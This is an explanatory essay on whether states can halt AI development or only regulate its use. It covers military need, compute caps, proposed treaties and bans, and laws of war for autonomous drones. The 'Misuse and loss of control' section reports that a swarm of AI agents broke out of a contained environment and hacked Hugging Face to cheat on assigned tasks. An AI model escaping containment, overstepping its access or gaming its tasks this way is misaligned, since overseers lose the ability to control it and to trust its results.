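# Can AI development be stopped, or only regulated? The argument from national defence

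## What stopping AI and regulating its use would mean

Governments, companies and scholars disagree about whether states can stop the development of artificial intelligence (AI) or can only regulate what people do with it. Those who think a stop is impossible usually argue that armed forces need AI and that no country will give it up while its rivals keep it, as the law professor John McGinnis did in a 2010 essay. Others reply that governments could halt at least the most advanced systems, and some see national security as a reason to do so.

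Part of the disagreement comes from the word "stop". It can mean closing every university department that works on AI, or forbidding one kind of machine that nobody has built yet. A good argument against closing the departments may not apply to a ban on the machine. Here, a halt means stopping the development of AI above a stated level of capability or computing power. A halt is unilateral if one state stops alone and mutual if rival states stop together. Prevention is broader and covers any law, treaty or threat that aims to keep people from building a kind of AI at all. Regulation of use sets rules on what people may do with AI, and under what human control, without restricting its development.

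### Large models and small ones

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a question or a photograph into an output. An automated process called training, rather than a person, adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. Modern systems have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants a worldwide halt. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or four trillion trillion operations.

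Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it refers to change as the technology improves. These models can write software, summarise reports and answer questions about chemistry. Few organisations can make one, because training requires thousands of specialised chips running for weeks. Lamberth and Scharre report in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that the compute used to train leading models grew ten billionfold between 2010 and 2022. Running a finished model takes far less compute, so a government that wants to control AI through computing power has its best chance before training ends.

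Many weapons rely on much smaller models. The Russian Lancet, a loitering munition (a drone that searches for a target and crashes into it), reportedly picks targets with AI (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*). The model in such a drone has to recognise a vehicle in a camera image but doesn't have to write software. The compute needed for narrow skills like this also falls quickly. On ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures for testing image recognition, the compute needed to reach a given score halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021, a roughly four-thousandfold fall. Limiting giant data centres would therefore do very little to stop anyone from obtaining such a model.

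Headquarters software is harder to classify. Defense Llama, which the American firm Scale AI has demonstrated, helps with command and targeting but also writes reports. Writing reports is closer to what large general models do. People disagree about how much national defence depends on such software.

### Why there is no military programme to close

Private firms build general AI models mainly for civilian markets, and armed forces adapt them. This is why people call AI dual-use and why Lamberth and Scharre compare it to electricity or the internal combustion engine. It also means that AI has no equivalent of the plants a state can shut when it renounces nerve gas.

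The civilian and military uses of large models are especially hard to separate. A model that is good at programming and biology can, by default, help someone carry out a cyberattack or a biological attack, without a military engineer adding the ability. Adapting a model to a new task is also cheap, because fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on specialised material, doesn't repeat the expensive first training run. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the gap between civilian and military applications unusually small, and they list 26 military systems from nine countries, many of which rely on models and tools from civilian research.

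A ban on military AI alone seems unworkable, since no government can take AI away from its army without taking it away from banks and hospitals. But dual-use also means that armed forces depend on civilian suppliers for the largest models, and the cost of training has left only a handful of companies at the frontier. A limit on what those companies may train would therefore reach the armed forces as well, though the civilian economy would have to give up the same models.

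### From a ban on research to rules on use

The strongest measure would be a ban on AI research. It would forbid anyone, whether at a university, a firm or a military laboratory, to study or improve AI of any sort. Armed forces could keep the systems they own but would get no further improvements to them, even to the image recogniser in a drone. The older word for giving up a whole line of technology is "relinquishment", which comes from a 2000 essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy.

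Such a ban is hard to define because people do not agree on where AI ends and ordinary software begins. Lamberth and Scharre compare it to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization". Even Scher and colleagues, who want prevention more than most, would forbid only research that leads towards superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every mental task) or that would make their treaty impossible to check. They would allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars. They think that perhaps tens of thousands of people, at most, have the skills to do the forbidden research.

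The proposed treaty's main instrument is a cap on training compute. It would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. It would bind the states that sign, led by the United States and China, and through them anyone who owns more than 16 top-end chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025), since larger clusters would have to be kept in monitored facilities. Armed forces could keep existing models but would not get their successors. The treaty would also limit research, because a cap alone would become less effective over time. The compute required for a given ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take 10²² in a little over four years, and could then be trained without approval.

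American lawmakers have drafted a looser cap. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass Congress. The House version would pause work on systems above 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department has staff and safety rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The treaty would therefore prohibit a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, but the pause would not apply to it.

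In another respect the bill is the stricter of the two. During the pause nobody could modify or fine-tune a covered system, and fine-tuning is one of the ways in which armed forces fit a general model to their own work. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, apply the penalties to any "person or entity" and list no exemption for the military. An army could presumably go on running the frontier model it had, but it could not retrain it for a new job. (A draft bill that the U.S. Senate's legislative counsel prepared in March 2026 goes after the hardware instead, with a moratorium on building new AI data centres.)

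A ban on superintelligence alone sounds much milder. Calls for one multiplied in 2025 and 2026, and Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports bills in the United States and the United Kingdom. Read literally, such a ban would forbid a machine that does not exist, so armed forces would lose a possible future weapon but nothing they have today.

What a ban would cover depends heavily on its drafting, though. The Sanders–Casar bill as introduced covers AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to the text quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The sponsors' summary sets a lower bar, AI that can "match or exceed" human performance. The bill also covers some systems short of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’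 ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile but close reading, points to six "precursor" traits, any one of which would make a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. They include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors' press release attributes both to today's models, so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems that frontier companies are already building.

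If that reading is right, a ban on possession would, despite its narrow name, restrict armed forces more than the treaty's cap would. The cap leaves existing models in place, while the ban would take them away, including models that can break into computers, which are obviously useful to any military.

The word "superintelligence" has become confusing. In September 2026 President Trump directed his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents. By that usage, he was talking about AI in general when he told the United Nations that the United States would "only encourage superintelligence". Sanders and Casar use the word in a much more specific sense.

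A ban on one class of weapon would forbid a product but leave AI research and training unrestricted. The usual candidate is the autonomous weapon system, a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The ban would bind the armed forces of the states that accept it, and what they would lose depends on how it defines these weapons. The United States has submitted a definition like the one above to the United Nations, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues note the complaint that it could cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. They also describe an influential rival definition, which includes a weapon only if it expands its own capabilities beyond human expectations without human intervention. Almost no weapon in service today would meet that definition, so a ban based on it would take almost nothing from the armed forces.

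Rules on use restrict a military least. Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would apply only to the Department of Defense. It would keep AI from controlling nuclear launches and restrict its use for monitoring people inside the United States without an individual legal basis. According to congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, the bill would also prohibit autonomous lethal force without strict human oversight and a written waiver that only the Secretary of Defense can give. It endorses aggressive adoption of AI in principle. The department would keep all its models but lose some options for using them in the field.

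### Where "AI cannot be stopped" is true

Lamberth and Scharre call a total prohibition on military AI unworkable, but in the same article they argue that restricting large-scale compute could be a particularly effective way to deny someone the most advanced AI. They argue this could work even if some chips get past the controls, because a violator would need a great many of them. The two claims are compatible. A small model in a drone cannot be recalled, and neither can a large model whose weights have spread. Meta's LLaMA, for example, a language model that the company had meant to share selectively, leaked onto a public message board. Restricting compute could still block a frontier model that nobody has trained yet, because its makers need the chips.

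The length of a halt also matters. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin, a former US Treasury official, describes a "collective fatalism" among AI companies, the belief that if someone can invent a technology, someone eventually will. Martin thinks this makes an indefinite pause impractical and says that companies hope to slow progress down instead. That may be right, but a belief about what will happen eventually doesn't show that a halt of five or ten years would fail. Someone who wants those years for safety research can accept the belief and still ask for the halt. It is a much more serious problem for anyone who wants a permanent ban.

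### Misuse and loss of control

People who want a halt worry about two dangers, which the measures above do not address equally well. One is misuse, meaning harm that people do with AI. The other is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intent and people cannot stop or correct them. Martin traces the alarm of September 2026 partly to an example of each. Anthropic, an AI company, had reported that users in unnamed countries tried to use its model Claude for research that could aid in building biological weapons. Over the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their assigned tasks. This loss of control was small in scale and far from permanent.

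If misuse is the main worry, who holds the AI matters a great deal. A government can, without contradiction, trust its own army with a model it would deny to a terrorist group, and it may see a rival's likely misuse as a reason to have the better model itself. Rules on use and controls on access are fairly well suited to this worry.

Loss of control differs from misuse because the owner's intentions no longer determine what the AI does. An army's superintelligence would be as dangerous as anyone else's, and a rule about permitted uses would do little to restrain a system that had stopped following instructions. Scher and colleagues rank loss of control as the worse danger because, they think, humanity could probably survive even catastrophic misuse but could not recover if AI permanently disempowered it. They still expect people who fear only misuse, war or mass unemployment to support a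 halt. Casar included both misuse and loss of control when he warned of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI".

Much of the concern about autonomous weapons involves neither misuse nor loss of control. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. No one has misused it, and its commanders can still switch it off, but people may die before anyone notices the errors. A ban on autonomous weapons or a strict rule on human oversight could prevent such errors, though neither would keep a company from losing control of a frontier model in its own data centre. A cap on training compute might prevent that loss of control, but it would not correct the targeting model.

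## The case that military need makes a halt impossible

The argument that defence rules out a halt is older than today's AI models. John McGinnis made it in 2010 in reply to Bill Joy, who had proposed ten years earlier that people give up the technology altogether.

### Joy's proposal

Joy was chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems when Wired published his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in 2000. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building materials and machines at the scale of molecules) and robotics, which for him included machines intelligent enough to replace people. Governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, from materials that are hard to get. Companies were developing the newer technologies for profit, and Joy thought knowledge alone might be enough to do mass harm with them.

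Joy considered defences first and rejected them. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested a nanotechnological shield, like an immune system for the planet, against dangerous self-copying machines. Joy replied that the shield might itself attack living things. He expected similar trouble with shields against robotics, which would come too late and be at least as dangerous to build as the threat itself. That left relinquishment, by which he meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

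Joy's model was the United States' decision to stop developing biological weapons, which it made alone and without preconditions. As Joy explains it, these weapons would have taken enormous effort to create, but rogue states and terrorists could then have copied them easily, so the country was safer not developing them.

Joy knew that compliance would be harder to check than with nuclear weapons, because commercial and military work on the new technologies is hard to separate. He wanted verification on an unprecedented scale, covering computer networks as well as buildings, with new protection for companies' intellectual property. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle when necessary. In 2000 he thought there was still time, because he saw the work as driven by habit, commerce and the wish to know rather than by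 a wartime enemy. But he warned that an arms race would be very hard to end once it began.

### McGinnis's reply

McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, held that military competition was already driving the work. His argument has six premises.

1. AI gives armed forces an advantage. McGinnis calls advances in computing essential to national defence, and he points to the billions of dollars that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was spending on systems that depend on them.
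2. No state is likely to give up that advantage alone.
3. If the United States did, the whole world would lose. In his view the country supplies a peace and security from which others benefit, and its withdrawal would give rogue states more reason to develop AI themselves.
4. A global agreement would fail because rogue states would not go along with it. He cites the trouble other governments were having with Iran and North Korea over nuclear arms.
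5. Nobody could verify an agreement. A nuclear bomb takes large facilities and relatively few technologies, whereas there are many routes to advanced AI, and research on it "can be done in a garage". Even a single government would struggle to enforce a ban on its own residents.
6. Scientists can't bring about a halt by themselves. Many would refuse Joy's oath because they don't share his forecast, many governments would override it for the sake of defence, and private industry would pay people well to ignore it. Those who wanted to keep the oath would have trouble predicting which discoveries lead to dangerous AI.

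McGinnis concludes that verifying a treaty to give up AI, or even one limited to AI weapons, is a "nonstarter".

He supports the first premise mainly with drones. American forces had ten Predators in use in 2001 and 180 at the end of 2007, and he thought robots might do most of the fighting within 20 or 25 years. But crews on the ground flew the Predator by remote control. Its success is good evidence that computing and communications matter in war, but rather weak evidence about the thinking machines that Joy feared, since a state could badly need better drones without needing superintelligence.

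Joy's example of biological weapons directly challenges the second premise, because a state did give them up alone. McGinnis doesn't discuss this example; he compares AI with nuclear weapons. He could reply that biological weapons add little to the strength of a country with a nuclear arsenal, while AI is useful to every branch of an army. That is probably true of AI in general, but it is less obvious for a system that its owner may be unable to control or that a thief can copy, which is the kind of technology Joy wanted to give up.

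The third premise depends on who is speaking. An official in Beijing could make the same argument with the countries swapped and conclude that China must not stop first. Both governments could be sincere, and each would then give the other a reason to hurry.

The fifth premise has aged worst. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, so nobody can do it in a garage. McGinnis allowed for such a change by calling prohibitions certain to be ineffective "at least under current technology and current geopolitics". His claim still holds for the image recogniser in a drone, but it has become doubtful for frontier AI. This also weakens the fourth premise, because a rogue state that cannot get the chips gains much less by refusing to sign.

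McGinnis treats the oath as Joy's main idea for putting relinquishment into practice. In Joy's Wired essay, the oath is one part of a plan that also includes monitoring and new rules on trade secrets. Most of that plan would remain even if every oath failed, so McGinnis has to rely on his claim that monitoring cannot work.

### What McGinnis wanted instead

McGinnis opposes heavy regulation of AI as well as prohibition, though people who believe AI can't be stopped often conclude that governments should regulate how it is used. He ends by urging governments to ask how much they should support AI instead of how they might slow it down.

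He wants public money for "friendly AI", which he defines as AI with human-like mental abilities that will not decide on its own to harm people. He thinks officials know too little to write detailed requirements for it, or even to describe the finished product well enough to offer a prize. So he would copy the National Institutes of Health, the American agency that funds medical research. Panels of computer scientists and cognitive scientists would choose projects that both advance AI and build in safeguards. The programme would start small and grow if it worked.

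McGinnis borrowed the term "friendly AI" from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In 2010 he noted that the institute considered relinquishment infeasible and seemed to want the government not to intervene. Scher and colleagues drafted their treaty at the same institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Funding friendly AI is also a kind of defence policy. McGinnis argues that if friendly AI kept a head start in computing power, it could help people find ways to counter more dangerous AI. Joy would have called this a shield and objected that it is made of the dangerous technology itself. McGinnis answers that there is no reason for AI to inherit the drive for power that evolution gave to animals. He thinks indifference to human welfare is the more likely problem, and that programmers can cure it by making the system weigh human values. He grants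 that malevolence could still emerge, for instance if researchers developed AI by having versions compete and keeping the winners, and he doesn't claim that his approach will certainly succeed.

His case against an American halt depends on this optimism more than it first appears. He writes that relinquishment would be a grave mistake *if* there is a substantial possibility of building AI compatible with human flourishing. If there isn't, his points about rogue states and inspections would still be reasons to doubt that a treaty could work, but a country would no longer protect itself by building AI first.

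McGinnis does accept some rules on use. He says that the ban on deliberately harming civilians should apply in full to robots, and that the duty to keep force proportionate might even become stricter, because an army has less need to protect robots than soldiers. But he takes these rules from the existing law of war, and could not have derived them from military need. If anything, military need counts against them, since a government too afraid of its rivals to stop developing AI may also be too afraid to limit how its forces use it. To get from military need to regulating use, one has to add a further claim, such as that the limits would put an army at little disadvantage or that its rivals would observe them too.

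### The argument since 2024

By 2024 the argument had moved from drones to superintelligence. That June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*. In its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he claims that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival is at stake in the race with China. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his forecast that superintelligence would become America's "most important national defense project".

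Aschenbrenner also warned that American research was so poorly secured that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. This complicates the case for racing, because if China was about to learn from American research, some of its progress depended on America's, and an American halt would have slowed both countries to some extent. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach reviews the forecasts and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Dubach also points out that Aschenbrenner's plan for a government takeover of the leading AI laboratories depends on the AI remaining controllable, which is much the same condition as McGinnis's.

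In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations. The first was for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission defines AGI as systems that equal or exceed human capabilities in all cognitive domains, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. The Washington Times (2024) described the aim as surpassing anything China had created.

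Joy had used the original Manhattan Project as a warning. Fear of a German atomic bomb made the project urgent, but the work went on after Germany surrendered, which he attributed mostly to the momentum it had built up. His account suggests that a crash programme can outlast the threat that justified it, so officials would need to keep checking what the rival is doing. It doesn't show that the commission was wrong about China.

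In September 2026, Cameron Stanley, the official in charge of the Pentagon's digital and AI work, responded to the calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to MeriTalk. He spoke on 23 September, hours before the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, was due to arrive in the United States. Stanley said that up to two million people a week were using GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for frontier AI, whereas perhaps 80,000 people had used any AI there before. He also mentioned a pilot programme to speed up defence contracting and efforts to update intelligence and logistics.

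"Unilateral disarmament" describes only part of what Stanley was rejecting. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had asked the whole industry to slow down. Senator Sanders had introduced a bill for a national pause but had also called on Trump and Xi to negotiate an international one. "Disarmament" is also a strong word for halting development, since GenAI.mil could keep running on its existing models. Stanley's figures are decent evidence that soldiers and officials find today's AI useful, but they don't show how much a country would lose by doing without the next model.

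President Trump's refusals have been broader. On 13 September he allowed for some "guardrails" but blamed the warnings about AI on "negative forces", and said he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). On 26 September he told reporters that the country "is not going to be putting on brakes", and he compared the fears about AI to climate change, which he calls a hoax (Al Jazeera, 2026, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*). On 29 September he promised to "never stifle" the technology (Mint, *Trump vows to never stifle AI*) and predicted a winner and a loser, with probably no second place (Mint, *Trump’s AI game plan*).

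He repeated the position in November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of "SI", or "super intelligence", his term for AI in general. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* has the same wording, but Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* has "robust" instead of "globalist". If he said "globalist", he was objecting to international rules, which would include a treaty on AI, while "robust" would also cover strict domestic laws. Whichever word he used, he had said in September that self-regulation by the companies and existing law enforcement would provide the safeguards.

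None of these remarks mentions the armed forces. Trump talks about economic growth and staying ahead of China, so his argument would still apply even if frontier AI turned out to have little military value.

Trump's reason for not making a deal also differs from McGinnis's. McGinnis thought an agreement was out of reach because rogue states would refuse and nobody could check compliance. When Trump explained on 29 September why he didn't want to cooperate much with China, he said, "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" That is one party's choice, and it is weak evidence about whether an agreement would work if both sides wanted it. The choice could also change. MyJoyOnline's *Trump rules out joint US-China venture to develop AI* cites a Politico poll from late September in which 44 per cent of the Trump supporters surveyed said they would prefer a pause in AI development, if one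 were possible.

Trump's other reason was that working with China would mean giving away secrets. That is a sensible objection to a joint venture, but a weaker one to a mutual halt, because two countries can agree not to build something without showing each other how to build it. Inspectors might still learn a good deal.

### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that defence makes a halt impossible may mean that a unilateral halt would be unwise, that rivals could never reach or enforce a mutual halt, or that people need AI to defend themselves against attackers who have it. One can accept any one of these claims and doubt the others.

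Stanley's remark is an example of the first claim. Calling a halt unwise doesn't show that it is impossible, since a government could halt alone and regret it. Showing that it would regret halting requires evidence that the most advanced AI gives an important military advantage, and that rivals would keep going and close the gap before the halt ended. If the United States were a year ahead, a six-month pause would use up at most half of that lead, assuming its rival didn't speed up, while a ten-year halt would presumably erase it. Trump gives the country's "leading by a lot" as a reason not to stop, but a large lead would also let it pause briefly without falling behind. One would also have to weigh the military loss against the danger of carrying on, because owning the first superintelligence isn't much of an advantage if it is likely to escape its owner's control.

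If the first claim is true, it rules out a long national ban or pause that takes effect whatever other countries do. That could include the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill, depending on how long it lasted. The claim doesn't rule out a treaty, or a law that takes effect only once China has passed a matching one. Rules on use would be ruled out only if they took away as large an advantage as a halt would.

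The second claim, that a mutual halt cannot be reached or enforced, needs evidence about the rivals' interests and about inspection. Governments that can inspect each other may still not want a deal, and others may badly want one but be unable to check compliance. A country that complied with a treaty while its rival cheated could even end up worse off than with no treaty. So the evidence has to cover how long a violation could stay hidden and how much the violator would gain in that time.

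The feasibility of a halt also depends on how many countries have to agree. McGinnis thought every rogue state would have to comply, because he believed anyone could do the research. Trump, by contrast, said in September that "there is nobody in third place" and "it's all between us and China," according to MyJoyOnline. If he is right, a halt at the frontier needs two willing governments and some means of keeping chips away from everyone else. His administration already tries to limit China's access to chips. Business Standard reports that in the days before the Shenzhen speech, the administration issued a rule requiring data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get an American licence before giving customers there access to advanced American chips. The purpose was to keep China and other adversaries from using computing power abroad. The rule is hard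 to reconcile with a belief that nobody can hold back AI development by controlling hardware, though it doesn't prove that such controls work.

Doubts about arms control need not lead to an unrestricted race. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) introduces a set of papers whose contributors collectively find traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI. They propose other forms of governance, such as an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian applications.

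If no mutual halt could ever be reached or enforced, the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would fail, and so would an international ban on superintelligence. McGinnis applies the same reasoning to weapons treaties, so on his version a ban on autonomous weapons would fail too. But a state could still halt alone if it judged that a frontier system would endanger it more than a rival's lead would. Joy understood the American decision to give up biological weapons in this way. The conclusion that no halt is worth attempting requires both of the first two claims, and many statements of the argument offer evidence for only one.

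In its modest form, the third claim is the hardest to deny. Criminals and terrorists won't sign a treaty, and nobody can recall a model whose weights have spread. So defenders will face attackers who use AI even if every government stops training new models tomorrow. The relevant evidence would compare how defenders fare with and without AI, and show whether they need a better model than the attacker's or only one as good. Work on cyber defence can supply some of this.

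If the third claim is true, a total ban on AI research or on possessing AI would be very hard to justify. The claim is weaker against a cap on training compute, because while the cap holds, attackers are limited to existing models, which defenders can use too. Defenders are at a disadvantage if an attacker secretly trains a better model while they obey the cap. For frontier AI, then, the third claim is strong only if attackers are likely to evade a halt.

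The argument also assumes that the defensive AI is safe to build, the point on which Joy and McGinnis disagreed about shields. There is less dispute about small models. An army that faces drones with image recognisers may well need image recognisers of its own, and these would be allowed under the proposed caps on training compute.

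## The case for regulating how AI is used

Even if armies are going to have drones with image recognisers, governments can still make rules about what those drones may attack. People who favour this approach would leave AI research free and hold users responsible for what they do with the results. Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, two of the best-known AI researchers, have argued for regulating applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. Ng compares AI to an electric motor, which can be used in a blender or a guided bomb. The European Union's AI Act mostly follows the same idea. It sets stricter rules for riskier uses, such as screening job applicants, and exempts systems built only for scientific research or military use.

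In *We should regulate, not ban killer robots*, the lawyer Jacob Turner responded to a 2017 open letter in which 116 experts, including Elon Musk, called for a ban on autonomous weapons. Turner expected a ban to fail for much the same reason as McGinnis: China, Russia and the United States were already developing these weapons and wouldn't want to lose the advantage. McGinnis wanted governments to fund friendlier AI, but Turner wanted them to agree on legally binding codes for when and how armies may use AI.

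### Reasons to regulate the act

Turner's main technical point is that one program can serve many purposes. Software that finds a missing person could also find someone for a missile to kill. Unlike a ban on the software, a law against the killing would let rescuers keep using it. This argument works well for general-purpose software but less well for a product with only one plausible use, such as a drone carrying a warhead. Turner would allow the armed drone too, because he thinks machines that don't get tired, angry or vengeful could spare civilians, though that depends on the machines working as intended.

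Military use of AI also leaves evidence. A strike leaves wreckage and often witnesses, so an investigator can start from the harm and work back to whoever ordered it. Someone improving an image recogniser may leave nothing but files on a laptop, although training a frontier model is much harder to hide. Wreckage doesn't show whether a person or a program chose the target, so an investigator needs records from the army that fired to find that out.

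Governments may also find limits on use easier to accept, because such limits take away little capability. An army that gives up attacks on civilians loses much less than one that gives up AI. But a rule may be easy to accept because it changes very little. The historical evidence for rules on use is also mixed, since Lamberth and Scharre find that in wartime complete bans have generally held better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances.

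Turner's last argument is that a ban could lose the chance to set common standards. If the leading military powers ignored it, they would build autonomous weapons without any, and he cites climate change to show how hard it is to regulate a technology late. This is a good reason not to pursue a ban alone, but a weaker reason to reject one, because diplomats can ban the worst weapons and write rules for the rest in the same document, as the United Nations talks described below have tried to do.

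Simmons-Edler and colleagues add a reason that matters mostly to researchers. They fear that governments will treat civilian AI as a military asset and start restricting publications and scientists' travel. They would rather regulate weapons, and they propose extra oversight for systems that meet two conditions. First, the system must need modern AI to function, in a way that brings risks such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar surroundings. Second, the AI must contribute to decisions about lethal force, even if it only gives advice. Headquarters software that recommends targets would meet both conditions. The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the late 1980s that homes in on radar signals, would not, because its simple tracking is predictable.

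### A drone under the laws of war

Suppose an army has a loitering munition with a small model trained to recognise tanks. In one mode, the munition sends a picture to an operator, who approves or refuses the attack. In the other, the operator sets an area and it attacks any tank it recognises there. Some real loitering munitions can switch between these modes.

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, apply in both modes. They come mainly from the Geneva Conventions, later treaties and custom, and they bind every party to an armed conflict, including rebel groups. They impose duties on states and individuals, not on the machine. In the first mode, the people responsible for the strike must consider three questions.

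1. *Distinction.* Is this a military target? An enemy tank is, but a tractor that the model has mistaken for one isn't. Nor may the operator attack crew members who have climbed out to surrender.
2. *Proportionality.* Would the expected harm to civilians be excessive compared with the military advantage? A tank in an empty field is an easy case and a tank beside a full school is a hard one. Turner notes that no fixed ratio settles such cases, so commanders judge them one at a time.
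3. *Precautions.* Have the attackers done what is feasible to confirm the target and reduce the harm, and can they call off the strike if the situation changes?

The drone's recommendation is evidence that the target is a tank, but it is little help in deciding whether that tank is worth destroying, because the model only recognises tanks. An operator who approves every picture without looking properly has not checked the identification or judged whether the strike is worthwhile.

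In the second mode nobody sees the tank before the drone dives, so the commander has to answer all three questions before launch, for every tank the drone might find. That could be possible for a twenty-minute flight over desert where only enemy armour is moving. It would be very hard for a drone that circles a town all day, since children may leave the school or a crew may surrender after the commander has decided.

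Governments disagree about whether the law requires a human in this role. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, which covers UN talks in 2025, records an American argument that human control isn't itself a requirement of the laws of war. Britain accepted this but replied that armies can't comply with those laws without human control. If machines could tell targets from civilians better than soldiers can, the British argument would be weaker, unless states had by then made human control a rule in its own right.

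The attacker's own commanders, military lawyers and courts do most of the checking. International courts can try some war crimes, but only years later and where they have jurisdiction. Turner praises the Geneva Conventions as a successful example of regulation, but they rely heavily on armies policing themselves.

### Reviews before the drone goes to war

Some rules apply before a weapon is used. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether the law would forbid a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The duty binds states that joined the treaty, which the United States and Türkiye have not, although the United States reviews weapons under its own policy. Each government reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result.

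Lawyers reviewing the tank-hunting drone would need to know where the army had tested it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe may do badly in the tropics. A legal review based on those tests would be sound for Europe but close to worthless for a jungle war, and a software update could make it out of date even in Europe.

The Pentagon's more detailed procedure, Directive 3000.09, was first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The exceptions include some defensive systems that a person supervises,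 such as those that shoot down incoming missiles.

The drone would need both reviews in its second mode. Its developers would have to show, among other things, that it works as expected in realistic conditions and that it will stop or request input from the operator if it can't finish the attack within the commander's limits.

The directive binds only the US Department of Defense, so it doesn't cover an ally or the Central Intelligence Agency. The department's own officials do the checking, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. In 2026 the directive was still a department policy and not an act of Congress, so the Pentagon's leaders could rewrite it themselves. Senator Slotkin's bill would put a stricter limit into law.

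The United States also tried to spread such practices abroad. It launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. More than fifty states have endorsed it. They pledge to review weapons for legality, put senior officials in charge of high-stakes applications, define each system's uses clearly and test it for them, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

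But the declaration isn't legally binding, and nobody inspects the states that endorse it. China and Russia haven't endorsed it. It is probably most useful among allies, who can compare testing methods without worrying much about cheating.

### What the UN expert group adopted

The widest agreement so far was reached in Geneva in September 2026. A group of government experts had spent three years on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that limits or bans weapons such as blinding lasers. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, though delegates actually finished on the 5th, after the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed stopping the clock.

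The report centres on a set of elements for a possible agreement. Swiss diplomats described the design in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session on 3 September, as a "two-tier approach" that prohibits certain systems and regulates the others. In United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch presented the result and listed its parts: a description of autonomous weapons, the relevant laws of war, a requirement of human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, and rules on responsibility.

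The description covers the tank-hunting drone. On the last day, according to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch explained that it depends on what a system can do, not on the purpose its designers had in mind. A drone that can attack on its own is therefore covered, even if its makers expected an operator to approve most strikes. Coverage also depends on the operator's instructions. The drone is covered if it chooses its own targets within a class, such as "tanks", but seems not to be if the operator has already picked out one particular formation for it to attack.

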